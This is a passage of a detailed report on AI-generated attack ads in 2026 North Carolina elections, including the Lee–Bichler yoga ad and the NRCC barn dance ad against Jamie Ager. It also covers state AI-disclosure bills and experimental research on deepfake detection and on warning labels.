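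Some of Morgan's ads accused Lee, a lawyer, of using his office to help his clients. They said he had secured the city's approval for a large development over its planners' objections. Lee went to court to stop the ads, and his lawyers sent cease-and-desist letters to local television stations, WHQR (2022) reported. If the ads included Morgan's voice or picture, the no-censorship rule prevented the stations from pulling them. The case was settled, according to Carolina Journal's *Defamation lawsuit over controversial political ad in NC Senate race settled*, and Morgan had to admit that one ad was "not based in actual fact".

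Two years later, Lee received a cease-and-desist letter from David Hill, a doctor and the 2024 Democratic candidate, over mailers that said Hill supported "sex change surgery for children". A lawyer for Lee's campaign replied that Hill had misread the mailer's citations, Carolina Journal reported. The lawyer also pointed to Hill's involvement with the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had published policies supporting gender-affirming care. Lee's side was holding Hill responsible for the positions of an organization he belonged to, and the 2026 ad uses the same method with a much weaker connection.

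In 2016, the state Republican Party paid for harsh ads against an earlier opponent of Lee's, and Lee said he had asked the party to stop. The Committee to Elect Michael Lee sponsored the ad against Bichler, and Lee acknowledged that he had approved it.

### The yoga class

The ad opens with an AI-generated version of Bichler leading two other people through basic stretches. A narrator says that some liberals "lean to the left" and some "stretch all the way to woke", but that Bichler is "totally bonkers".

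As the narrator moves on to specific accusations, the fake Bichler bends into an impossible pose, with one leg curled around her arm. She sways, and WHQR's columnist assumed that her facial expression was also meant to look "bonkers". Another shot shows her striking a gong.

Bichler never speaks in Lee's ad, and only the narrator makes accusations, so viewers can tell that the words come from Lee's side. By contrast, the fake Ossoff in the shutdown video and the fake Hochul in Blakeman's July ad both confess to something.

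The AI disclosure reads, "You guessed it! AI was definitely used to generate these silly video clips." It is accurate and clearer than the tiny "AI" in the corner of Blakeman's basketball video. It is also another joke, which encourages viewers to see the clips as harmless fun. It gives no information about whether the accusations are true.

The ad ran on television, and the campaign also sent mailers with AI pictures. Bichler told WHQR that she noticed the AI in the mailers first and "wasn't sure the person pictured was supposed to be me". Voters who had never seen her could easily have assumed the person was her.

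The no-censorship rule protected the television ad if it included Lee's own voice or picture.

### The two accusations

The narrator first accuses Bichler of having the support of groups who would "defund the police, let criminals walk free, and give free healthcare to illegals". The ad cites "American Friends Service Committee, 2/26".

The American Friends Service Committee is a Quaker organization based in Philadelphia. Its goals include abolishing prisons, jails and detention centers, and it offers migrants legal services and humanitarian relief. The ad's description of the group's views on crime has some basis in those goals, but WHQR's account of them mentions no plan for free healthcare.

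The bigger problem is the connection to Bichler. When WHQR asked for evidence, Lee sent a screenshot of what looked like a web search result. It showed the group's name above two links, one to NGP VAN, a data platform that Democratic campaigns use, and one to Bichler's campaign launch party at a brewery in January. The "2/26" in the ad appears to be the date of the search.

Bichler said she had never heard of the group before she saw the ad, and she suspected a glitch in the search results. That is plausible because many organizations use the same platform, and a search engine could have put one customer's name above another's page. WHQR looked through Bichler's campaign finance reports and promotional material and found no other link between her and the group. As a charity, the group is not allowed to endorse candidates. It did not answer WHQR's questions.

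WHQR's columnist called the claim "flimsy" and probably false. Lee told Port City Daily, another local outlet, that his team was looking into it. When WHQR asked him twice for more evidence, he only sent the screenshot again. Even if the group had supported Bichler, that would not have shown that she shared its views. She told WHQR that she wanted to fully fund local police and keep criminals behind bars.

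The second accusation, that socialists recruited Bichler to run, has more basis than the first. The ad cites the February 16 episode of *Strict Scrutiny*, a podcast about the Supreme Court, in which co-host Kate Shaw asked listeners to support Bichler. Bichler had learned of a candidate recruitment program from the show, and Shaw said that she "filled out an online form, not knowing where it would lead". The program belongs to Vote Save America, a political committee that began as a project of the podcast's owner, Crooked Media. The committee later gave Bichler's campaign $6,800, the maximum allowed.

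"Recruited" is therefore a fair word, although Bichler approached the program herself and the Democratic caucus in the state senate also helps choose candidates. "Socialists" is much harder to defend. Former aides to Barack Obama founded Crooked Media, and members of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) would probably find the company's politics too cautious. Lee did not answer when WHQR asked whether he meant the DSA or was using the word loosely, as some conservatives do for anyone left of center.

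The weakest claim in the ad is therefore the one about the Quaker group, and Lee's campaign did not need AI to make it.

### Bichler's objection and Lee's defense

By August 28 the candidates were disputing the ad, Alonso (2026) reported in *N.C. Senate candidates clash over controversial campaign ad* for the Wilmington television station WWAY. Bichler made two complaints.

Bichler disputed the accuracy of the ad's claim about the Quaker group. She had a cease-and-desist letter sent over it and asked Lee to retract it, but in early September she said she had received no response. Candidates elsewhere were also turning to lawyers over AI attack ads, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). But Bichler described her letter as a response to the false claims, which gave her the stronger legal argument because a false statement of fact can be defamatory,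 while North Carolina had no law against showing her in a twisted pose.

She also objected to the use of her body. She told WHQR it was "disconcerting" to watch her likeness move around on a screen, and "incredibly creepy" that Lee felt comfortable making "my body and my voice do absolutely anything that he chooses". The ad did not use her voice, so that part of her complaint is about what the technology allows rather than what the campaign did.

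She also said that Lee could have hired a local film crew but had instead bought "AI slop", and that he had chosen to support data centers over the local film community. Wilmington has been a center of film and television production since the 1980s.

Lee told WHQR that the use of a computer did not matter. "The line is deception," he wrote, and he said nobody should use AI to make voters believe that a real person had said or done something they had not. He thought the ad was well clear of that line because "no human body can be twisted like that", Bichler doesn't speak, and nobody would mistake the scene for a real event.

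The two candidates met at a forum in Wilmington on September 3. Smelser (2026) reported in *N.C. Senate candidates Lee, Bichler clash over AI ad* that they argued over the ad and discussed data centers, film incentives, transportation and the transfer of water between river basins. Bichler's criticism of the ad also involved data centers and film.

Lee's answer about the pose is convincing, but he was defending only the pictures. His claim to WHQR that the ad "didn't deceive anyone" is doubtful, because viewers had no way of knowing that the evidence for one of its two accusations was a search result.

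### Why an impossible picture can still demean

Some AI attack ads are more obviously fake than others, as Goldin noted in September, and Lee's is among the most obvious. Viewers could recognize the pose as fake without a label or any knowledge of Bichler, because nobody can wind a leg around an arm. The salon pictures of Ossoff could mislead people because a senator could plausibly be photographed getting a haircut.

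The opening seconds are more realistic. Bichler teaches yoga, and a short clip of her leading a class could pass for genuine footage. This does little harm, since it shows her doing her job, but the joke depends on viewers recognizing a real woman in a believable setting before her body does something absurd.

The twisted pose the campaign gave Bichler makes the picture obviously false, but it also illustrates the narrator's claim that she is "bonkers". Viewers who know the pose is impossible still see a recognizable person look ridiculous. Some of the people who contacted WHQR dismissed the ad as obvious parody, and a few found it funny. Others thought it unfairly disparaged a woman who teaches yoga and runs a small business. The gong and the stretching also mock yoga, and so partly mock her students.

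A label doesn't remedy this, because labels correct mistaken beliefs and hardly anyone can have believed that Bichler's leg bent that way. Lee's ad had a label, and Bichler objected to the pictures just as strongly.

A rule requiring consent, like the one Hochul had proposed in New York for the 90 days before an election, would address Bichler's objection more directly. Bichler did not ask for such a rule by name, but she described Lee's ad as "the theft of a person's likeness to build a fantasy about her". But almost no candidate would agree to appear in an opponent's attack ad, so in practice a consent rule would let politicians veto AI ridicule of themselves, even when they deserve it.

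The Supreme Court has been unwilling to give public figures that power. In 1988 it ruled against the minister Jerry Falwell, who had sued *Hustler* magazine over a parody in which he described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The jury had found that no reasonable person would take the parody as fact. The court held that a public figure cannot collect damages for the distress such a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The *Hustler* parody was far crueler than Lee's ad. Under that rule, Bichler would have had little chance of winning a lawsuit over the pose alone.

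### Whether AI caricature is new

Political artists have distorted their subjects' bodies for centuries. In 1871 the cartoonist Thomas Nast drew William Tweed, the corrupt boss of New York City's Democratic machine, with a bag of money for a head. Ad-makers use subtler tricks, such as choosing unflattering photographs or cutting to an opponent who appears to laugh at a sad moment.

Political campaigns also used invented scenes before AI. In Maryland's 1950 Senate race, opponents of Senator Millard Tydings circulated a picture that seemed to show him talking with Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party. They had joined two separate photographs, and the caption called the result a "composite". Tydings lost the election. The picture was labeled, like Lee's ad, but it was believable and much more damaging.

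In 2024, a Democratic-leaning committee called Americans for Prosparody made an AI ad parodying Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina. The group planned to spend a million dollars on its campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Robinson faces novel attack from parody group backing AI satire ads*. Its founder, Todd Stiefel, said the ad made fun of both Robinson's extremism and AI, as WFMY's *Fully AI-generated political ad parodies Lt. Gov. Mark Robinson's campaign* reported. WHQR's columnist remembered the graphics as "horrible" and did not recall anyone in either party worrying about the use of Robinson's likeness. An objection in principle to Lee's ad would also apply to the Robinson ad, although the latter relied on things Robinson had actually said.

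John Coleman, who works on AI policy for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told WHQR that the printing press, photography and radio had each made it easier to spread bad speech that was hard to check. He thought defamation law could handle some misuses of AI and that voters and rival candidates could answer the rest.

One argument for treating AI differently is that an AI clip looks like a camera recording, while readers can see that a cartoon is a drawing and expresses the artist's opinion. Bichler and many of the people who spoke to WHQR also felt that creating footage of a person was fundamentally different from misusing existing footage. An editor working with existing footage has to find a moment when the candidate looked foolish, but someone using AI can invent one.

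The columnist also speculated that even an obviously fake AI image, if realistic, might leave a stronger impression than a cartoon because the brain processes it differently. Coleman did not accept this idea, which he thought would amount to treating any use of AI as "de facto defamation".

AI has made realistic fakes easier to produce, and even a state senate campaign can now afford a fake video. That matters most when the scene could be true. A picture as absurd as Bichler's pose is close to a cartoon, and the law has good reason to treat it like one. But Lee's campaign produced what looked like footage of her body, not a drawing that stood for her. She can reasonably mind that more than a cartoon, even if it doesn't mislead voters.

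### What North Carolina law required

North Carolina had no law on AI in campaign ads in autumn 2026. Existing law requires political ads in print, on television or on radio to disclose who sponsored them, according to a bill summary by North Carolina General Assembly staff. Lee did not have to disclose the use of AI, but he told WHQR he did so "because it's the right thing to do".

Lee had co-sponsored Senate Bill 88, which would have required campaigns to disclose AI in ads "portraying misleading or false content", according to the bill's title in the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 88 (2023-2024)* (2023). Most of the bill dealt with other election rules, including signature checks on absentee ballots.

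Axios' *NC looks to regulate AI use in political ads* (2024) reported that each chamber of North Carolina's legislature passed its own proposal in late June 2024 but not the other's. The House version, House Bill 1072, was broader, covering any political ad made with AI, including phone calls, texts and emails, whether or not the ad was misleading. The bill was still in a Senate committee that October, according to The Daily Tar Heel (2024), the student newspaper at Chapel Hill.

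| Bill | What it would have done | How far it got | Would it have covered Lee's ad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 88 (2023–24) | Required disclosure of AI in misleading or false ads | Passed the Senate, died in the House | Arguable |
| House Bill 1072 (2024) | Required a fixed notice on every political ad made with AI | Passed the House, stopped in a Senate committee | Yes |
| Senate Bill 880 (2024) | Banned unlabeled deceptive deepfakes of candidates for 90 days before an election | Did not pass | Probably not |
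| House Bill 934 (2025) | Made it a crime to create or share certain deepfakes without consent | Stopped in a House committee | Only if Lee meant to deceive |
| House Bill 1161 (2026) | Banned AI in all political ads | Stopped in a House committee | Yes, even with a label |

Whether Senate Bill 88 covers the ad is arguable because the pose is false but not misleading. Lee's joking disclosure would not have been enough under House Bill 1072. The bill's text, from the North Carolina General Assembly, required the sentence "This advertisement was created using artificial intelligence," and leaving it out would have been a misdemeanor, according to the UNC School of Government's *Require Disclaimer/Use of AI in Political Ads* (2024).

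Democrats introduced Senate Bill 880 the same year, as WRAL's *Democrats aim to ban 'deepfake' images in North Carolina* reported. Lee's ad came out about ten weeks before the election, within the 90-day period. But the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 880* applied only to "deceptive and fraudulent" deepfakes, and it allowed even those if they carried a prominent notice with the required wording.

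WFAE's *NC House could regulate AI, including making 'deepfakes' a crime* (2025) reported that House Bill 934 had sponsors from both parties. The bill would have punished people who made or distributed a deepfake to harass someone, injure a candidate or influence an election. The person shown could also have sued for $1,000 each time someone redistributed it, plus punitive damages. WHQR thought the bill would likely cover Lee's ad. But according to the UNC School of Government's *AI Regulatory Reform Act* (2025), the bill's definition included only recordings made "with the intent to deceive", and Lee could have cited the impossible pose and the disclosure as evidence that he didn't intend to deceive anyone. The House sent the bill to its election law committee on May 6, 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *NC HB934 2025* (2025), and it went no further. Another House bill from that spring, described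 in the UNC School of Government's *AI/Ban Deceptive Ads* (2025), also stalled in committee.

The most sweeping proposal came in May 2026. *Omnibus Artificial Intelligence Protections* (2026), a bill in the North Carolina General Assembly, would have barred candidates, parties and other sponsors from using AI in any political ad, including in "writings". A campaign that asked a chatbot to polish a script would have broken the law. The fine would have been ten times the cost of making and distributing the ad, and a convicted campaign committee could not have raised money for two years. The bill exempted labeled AI content and parody, but only if the maker had no ties to a campaign or political action committee, so the label on the Bichler ad would not have protected Lee's committee. Courts would almost certainly have found a ban this broad unconstitutional.

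Despite their dispute, Lee and Bichler agreed to some extent about disclosure. He wanted a law "to regulate the deception, not the tool", and she said that requiring honesty about how a message was made does not restrict free speech. Coleman opposed even mandatory disclosure, which he regards as compelled speech. He also warned that a lawsuit can block an ad for a few weeks in the middle of a campaign, when the time matters most.

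Most of these bills were written to stop convincing fakes, but North Carolina saw few such fakes in 2026. Sheppard (2026), in *The 5 Scariest Uses of AI in N.C. Politics This Election*, described what appeared instead as mostly "weird, wild, or ham-handed". Michigan, which already had a law in force, had a similar experience. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that a legislator who co-sponsored the law had worried about fakes that would trick voters, but the state was getting exaggerated satire.

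### The result in District 7

Bichler defeated Lee on November 3. The next day, she talked about the ad again and discussed her priorities for office in an interview with WWAY (Smelser, 2026, *Jessica Bichler discusses Senate District 7 victory*).

The ad was risky in this district because voters who belong to neither party make up almost half of the county's electorate, and WHQR's columnist had warned in September that a negative ad could put them off. Lee lost, but that doesn't prove the ad had this effect, since the seat had changed hands before and Democrats did well across the country in 2026.

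North Carolina's unfinished bills expire with the legislative session at the end of the year. Supporters of a disclosure rule will have to introduce a new bill in 2027, when Bichler will be able to vote on it.

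## The barn dance ad against Jamie Ager in western North Carolina

In the second half of October 2026, Republicans released an AI-edited ad that showed Jamie Ager, a Democratic candidate for the US House, dancing with a drag queen at a barn dance with children present. Unlike Lee's ad against Bichler, it had no label and showed nothing physically impossible. It also drew on a festival that Ager's family farm held in 2019.

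Ager sells pasture-raised meat from a farm in Fairview, near Asheville. He was running in the 11th District, which covers most of western North Carolina. No Democrat had won the district since 2010. The Republican incumbent, Representative Chuck Edwards, suspended his campaign in August. WHQR reported that Republicans replaced him with Jennifer Balkcom, a state legislator, about twelve weeks before the election.

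The National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the campaign arm of House Republicans, paid for the ad, and Balkcom's campaign authorized it, according to *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* (Bitzer, 2026).

### Ager's own line about barn dances

The ad opens with a clip from Ager's own commercial, in which he yells, "Do you know what we need more of in Washington, D.C.? Barn dances!" Bitzer compared the two openings and found that the Republican version adds a pride flag behind Ager and then drag queens in the crowd. According to Out's *Drag queens issue cease and desist to GOP candidate* (2026), a narrator says that Ager hosted a barn dance with drag queens and children.

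The ad then shows Ager dancing with a partner who looks like Nova, a drag performer from Asheville. *Republicans defend AI drag queen attack ad amid backlash*, a Newsweek article by Joe Edwards (2026), quotes the punchline that Ager "talks like you and me on TV" but is "dancing with they/them". The line adapts a 2024 Trump campaign ad, which said that Kamala Harris was "for they/them" and Trump was "for you".

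The farm does hold barn dances. ASAP's *Barn Dance with Old Charlotte Highwaymen* (2024), a listing on a local farming group's calendar, advertises one from June 2024 with a bluegrass band, a square dance caller, cider and a food truck. The Republican ad takes the phrase "barn dances" from Ager and applies it to a different kind of event from five years earlier.

Starting with real footage also makes the fake harder to spot. Viewers who had seen Ager's commercial would recognize the first seconds, and nothing on screen marks where the real footage ends. The ad doesn't disclose its use of AI, but it does cite an article from Breitbart, a conservative news site, beside the AI-generated images.

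### What happened at the farm in 2019

Breitbart's October 16 article describes the "Fantasy Festival at the Farm", a six-hour public event that Hickory Nut Gap, the Ager family's farm, held on May 4, 2019. The organizers told people to "put on your fairy wings or Vader helmet" and promised games for all ages. They also promised two costume contests, one for children 12 and under and one for everyone older.

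The program included puppeteers, fire dancers and the Beer City Sisters, an Asheville drag and advocacy group. Accounts differ on how openly the farm advertised drag. Out, relying on the television station WYFF, reported that the farm advertised the event as featuring drag queens. Joe Edwards found that the public listing named the group but did not specifically advertise a drag performance or mention Sister Domina Trix or Sister Helen Bedd, the two performers Republicans later named. Edwards's account is more precise, though anyone in Asheville who knew the group would have known that its members wore drag.

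| What the ad shows or says | What is on record |
|---|---|
| Ager hosted a barn dance | His family's farm hosted a costume festival |
| Drag queens took part | The program listed a drag group; Ager's campaign says it did not come |
| Children were present | The festival was open to children and had a contest for them |
| Ager danced with Nova | Nova says she had never met Ager or visited the farm |

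Ager's role in the festival is unclear. As an owner he can fairly be called a host, but that doesn't show that he chose the entertainers, knew who was on the program or attended. The number of visitors is also uncertain. The event drew about 1,500 responses on Facebook, but people who respond often don't attend.

### The fact check and the committee's defense

The News & Observer, a Raleigh newspaper, published a fact check on October 24. It asked the NRCC for evidence that Sister Domina Trix or Sister Helen Bedd had attended the festival, and the committee provided none, Joe Edwards reports. The newspaper also noted the missing AI disclaimer.

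It's reasonable to expect the accuser to provide the evidence, but the committee's silence doesn't prove that the performers stayed away. Ager's campaign said they did, and it had an obvious interest in saying so. A photograph of either performer at the farm that day would have helped the Republicans far more than the AI pictures did.

NRCC spokesperson Reilly Richardson told Newsweek that the committee "stands by the ad". He accused Ager of hosting events that exposed young children to "inappropriate performances" by people like the two Sisters, and said Ager owed voters an explanation. Richardson also said, correctly, that the committee complied with North Carolina law, which does not require a label, although Lee labeled his ad under the same law.

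Richardson defends the ad by citing what Ager's farm hosted, but the ad depicts Ager himself dancing with someone. Even a full program of drag performances at the farm in 2019 would not be evidence that he did so. The ad uses Nova's likeness for the dancing scene, and Nova is not one of the performers Richardson named.

The committee could have accurately said that in 2019 Ager's farm advertised a drag group on the program of a festival open to children, even though the group did not appear. Some voters would have objected to that and others would not. But that ad would have had only a seven-year-old event listing to show on screen, and it would have left open whether Ager had anything to do with the booking. The AI pictures obscure this uncertainty by placing him on the dance floor.

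### Why Ager could not simply deny it

Ossoff could answer the fabricated shutdown speech simply by denying that he said it. Ager had no equally complete answer. If he said that he never danced with drag queens in his barn, Republicans could ask whether his farm had invited any. The truthful reply would be that the farm had advertised a drag group, which then didn't come. Ager would then be discussing who was invited to a children's costume contest, as his opponents wanted.

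Ager released a video statement calling the ad "100 percent fake AI generated lies" and using an expletive for the rest. A campaign spokesperson gave WYFF a narrower reply, saying that the group ultimately did not attend.

Ager's version is more forceful but goes too far, because the festival took place and the opening line was his own. It also shows how a deepfake can help its target. Once people know the pictures are fake, a candidate can use that to dismiss the true part of the accusation too. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the researcher Persily says the bigger danger of AI media is that bad actors will dismiss real things as deepfakes. Ager didn't go that far, since the spokesperson acknowledged the event, but voters who heard only "100 percent fake" would not have learned that the festival took place.

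The spokesperson's version is more accurate but probably less persuasive, because it takes longer to say and replaces a vivid scene with a duller one in which some entertainers didn't turn up. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure doing something bad "might still have negative emotions about them", even when they recognize that the ad is synthetic. If so, some of the damage can remain even after voters accept a correction.

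Reporters face a similar problem. WHQR's columnist, writing about attack ads in general, complained that the claims in a 30-second ad can take days to check, and that what the ads suggest overshadows even their legitimate claims. The News & Observer published its fact check eight days after the Breitbart article and ten days before the election, when early voting was already under way.

### The performers who were not running for anything

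Unlike Ager, Nova had not chosen to enter politics, but the ad showed voters her likeness as an example of what was wrong with him. She joked on Instagram that she had enjoyed being on the news "for a second", then called it "a scary situation" and asked what else people might do to demonize drag performers if they could use AI to falsify an event like this.

Nova and another performer, Divine Holeburn, demanded that the NRCC and Balkcom's campaign stop using their likenesses by November 2 or face possible legal action. The deadline was the day before the election and two days after early voting ended, so compliance by then would have come too late for many voters.

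Mike Tadych, a First Amendment lawyer, told the Asheville station WLOS that Nova might have a claim for misappropriation, the unauthorized use of a person's likeness, but cautioned that the Constitution gives political ads substantial protection. Nova's objection is still stronger than Bichler's in one respect. Candidates have to put up with a good deal of ridicule from opponents and can answer it in ads and debates, but a private performer with no connection to the candidate has less reason to expect it and fewer ways to respond.

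The ad's makers could have generated an imaginary drag queen instead of using a real performer's likeness and made the same point about Ager, though the scene would have been just as false.

### What Balkcom's authorization meant for broadcasters

The no-censorship rule protects a candidate's ad that includes the candidate's voice or picture, regardless of who pays for it. The NRCC's payment for this ad doesn't by itself make it an outside group's ad, because Balkcom authorized it. A party committee, unlike a super PAC, may plan and pay for ads together with a candidate.

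An authorized television ad almost always passes that test, because the candidate has to state in it that they approve the message. A station that received the barn dance ad as an authorized ad would have had to run it unedited, including the invented dance. It also could not have refused to sell Balkcom any airtime, because federal candidates have a right to buy reasonable amounts.

Without Balkcom's approval, a station could have refused the ad and would have risked a defamation suit by running it. Her approval moved the legal risk from the station to the sponsors and made a letter to the station nearly useless. The performers sent their demands to the committee and the campaign.

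Balkcom's campaign also had the ad on its YouTube channel, and the state Republican Party posted it on X, where the rule does not apply.

### Drag as a campaign theme in 2026

Republicans used the same theme in other races, often without AI. A Kansas ad against Adam Hamilton, a Methodist pastor and Democratic candidate for the Senate, showed him in front of footage of dancing drag queens and said he "preaches the gospel of woke". McCullough (2026), in *Why Republicans are focusing on transgender issues in competitive 2026 campaigns*, called the ad's editing misleading. Putting Hamilton in front of unrelated footage suggests a connection, but showing Ager and the performer touching, as the barn dance ad does, looks like proof of one.

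Bitzer, a political scientist who called the barn dance ad "guilt by association", thought Republicans hoped such attacks would motivate their base. Republicans had reason to worry about turnout in the 11th District. They made up nearly a third of registered voters there but, as of late October, had cast only a quarter of the early ballots. The Cook Political Report, which rates congressional races, had already moved the district to "Lean Democratic".

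### The result in the 11th District

Ager won on November 3. The Associated Press called the race at 8:53 p.m. (*Democrat Jamie Ager wins election to U.S. House in North Carolina's 11th*, 2026). He led 62 percent to 37 percent with 72 percent of the vote counted, according to the Hendersonville Lightning's *Ager, Russo, Kustin, Smith ride blue wave* (2026). Early counts in North Carolina include many early votes, so the final margin may differ.

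Balkcom lost, but that doesn't show that the ad backfired. She entered the race late, after the incumbent, Chuck Edwards, abandoned his reelection bid, and the House then censured him in September for "inappropriate conduct" toward aides, according to CBS News' *Democrats flip North Carolina's 11th District after Chuck Edwards abandoned reelection bid* (2026). Democrat Roy Cooper also won the state's open Senate seat the same night, and Wakeman (2026), in *Democrat Jamie Ager Wins in Closely-Watched Western N.C. House Race*, credits both the late ballot change and a "blue tide" for Ager's victory.

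### An earlier parody from the Democratic side

The barn dance ad is closer to the convincing fakes people had feared than most of what Sheppard saw in North Carolina, because a politician could plausibly dance with a drag queen at a barn dance.

The 2024 parody of Mark Robinson used a fake picture and voice, but Todd Stiefel, whose committee made it, told the Charlotte station WCNC that the AI Robinson made only claims that the real one had said or posted, according to WFMY News 2's website. Viewers could check those claims against Robinson's record. The ad against Ager instead opens with genuine words and then shows an invented event, so looking up the quotation would only make the rest seem more credible.

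Stiefel also told the Washington Examiner that he wanted people with little interest in politics to "let their guard down". That may get them to watch, but relaxed viewers are also less likely to look anything up.

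## What experiments and polls say about AI ads and labels

Blakeman said that everybody knew his videos were AI, and Lee said that his ad hadn't deceived anyone. Neither they nor most of their critics offered much evidence about actual viewers. Researchers can gather such evidence by showing a fake video to one group of people and something else to a comparison group, then asking both groups the same questions. No such test of the ads against Ossoff, Hochul, Mamdani, Bichler or Ager is on public record, so results from other videos apply to them only by analogy.

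### Whether viewers recognize an AI-made video

For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues collected 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and used seven recent video models to generate 2,420 imitations. People who watched a selection recognized 52.6 percent of the fakes. They recognized 74.5 percent and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two earlier collections, in which most fakes involve a swapped or animated face.

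Viewers identified 52.6 percent of the fake clips. The researchers call this near chance, but that slightly understates the viewers' ability, because they also recognized 76 percent of the real clips. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, they would score 64 percent overall, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Detection software also performed poorly. Nine detectors trained on older fakes scored between 44 and 70 on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, so a television station could not have relied on them to check an ad.

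The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound or captions, so they are a poor guide to Blakeman's July video, in which the fake Hochul asks voters to keep the state unsafe. They are a fairly good guide to the salon pictures of Ossoff or a muted clip on a phone. The participants also knew that they were looking for fakes, which people who see an ad while watching football usually aren't doing.

Viewers can recognize a deepfake by what the speaker says, even when the video looks real. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults. Americans saw a real speech by Nancy Pelosi or a deepfake in which she seemed to sympathize with the Capitol rioters. Dutch participants saw Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian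 Democrat, give a real speech or a fake anti-immigrant one. In both countries, people found the fakes far less believable than the real speeches, probably because the statements were so out of character.

This supports Blakeman's defense of his most absurd scenes, but not of the donor dinner, which shows nothing out of character for a governor. The 2021 fakes also had small visual glitches and used voice actors, so a similar video made in 2026 might be more convincing.

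Recognition rates vary too much between videos for one figure to fit them all. In an older British experiment, only 21.6 percent of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing (Hedrih, 2024, *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*).

Polls can't show how many voters AI ads have fooled, because people can report only the fakes they later found out about. Someone who still believes that Ossoff had that facial wouldn't report being fooled by it. The published figures also differ between two versions of the same story. The share of voters who said AI ads had fooled them is 40 percent in the headline of Scripps News' *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) and 43 percent in the headline of KXXV's *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this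 campaign* (2026).

### Whether a fake changes opinions of the person shown

In the Hameleers experiment, participants thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching the deepfakes, even though they doubted that the videos were real. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician beforehand. Those who already disliked Pelosi had such a low opinion of her that it could hardly fall further. The fakes didn't change broader political views, and Americans who saw the Pelosi video did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

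Seeing the video twice increased the damage among the Americans but didn't make the video more believable. By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded in both countries. If real ads work the same way, an ad shown close to the vote would do more damage than an earlier one. The Collins video came out a year before the general election, so any damage to Ossoff's reputation had plenty of time to fade. The barn dance ad against Ager appeared while people were voting. But a campaign can also run an ad for weeks, and the three-part survey didn't test that much exposure.

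*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade political deepfake videos on 443 people and compared them with the same kind of misinformation in text and synthetic audio. The videos made some participants remember scandals that never happened, and in some cases reduced their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent. But the videos weren't consistently more effective than text.

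The political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found much the same in 2021. In their experiment, deepfakes convinced nearly half of a representative sample of Americans that an invented scandal had happened. False headlines and audio each convinced about as many.

In a Utah Valley University study, deepfakes moved opinion as much as real recordings and scored at least as high on credibility, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

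These results count against the idea that video has special power over voters. But the experiments compare a fake video with a text that makes the same false claim, so they don't measure an ad-maker's ability to use pictures to suggest something the sponsor would not say outright, as the salon pictures of Ossoff did. A fair test would compare those pictures with what the Senate Leadership Fund would have been willing to say without them.

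### Whether a label reduces the effect

The most detailed evidence on warnings comes from three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). The two University of Bristol psychologists made their own videos so that nobody could have seen them before, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a video of a fictional local official named John Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar. Some saw a real recording of an actor admitting to taking a bribe, and others saw a deepfake of the same scene. Before the video, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. A comparison group saw a recording in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether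 Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), and explained their answer.

| Video | Warning | People | Average guilt rating | Called Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | None | 48 | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake | None | 37 | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | General | 40 | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 34 | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real recording | None | 39 | 2.18 | 89.7% |
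| Real recording | General | 39 | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real recording | Specific | 38 | 1.29 | 65.8% |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the real confession. The specific warning lowered the average rating from 2.14 to 0.62. People who hadn't heard the confession gave an average rating of −0.29, so the warning removed about three-fifths of the deepfake's effect. That fraction is a rough estimate because each group had fewer than 50 people.

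The deepfake still influenced some people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 people read the specific warning, watched the deepfake and agreed that it was fake, but 28 of them still used what Carter appeared to say in it to conclude that he was guilty. The third experiment replaced the official with a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, and the results were similar. The specific warning cut the share of people who believed the confession because of the video from 87.5 percent to 56 percent.

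Some of this may have a less worrying explanation. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter beyond what the video showed, and the whole story was fictional. Some may have assumed that the experimenters meant him to be guilty, or that a fake was unlikely to exist without some truth behind it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. Voters had years of other information about Ossoff and Hochul but much less about a first-time state senate candidate like Bichler, so the experiment may be a better guide to local races.

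The experiment also makes labels look more effective than they are in real ads, because participants read a plain warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake before it started. In the Collins video, the notice was tiny and the text of the post could cover it, and Paxton's notice appeared 20 seconds in. Scott Brennen, who studies AI labels, told NPR in a July report carried by Michigan Public that voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads at all.

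People have little reason to doubt a campaign when it admits that its own video is fake, which gives labels in ads one advantage over the warnings in most experiments. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that a warning doesn't help people see a fake's flaws for themselves, so they have to trust whoever issued it. They may dismiss a fact-checker or a platform as biased.

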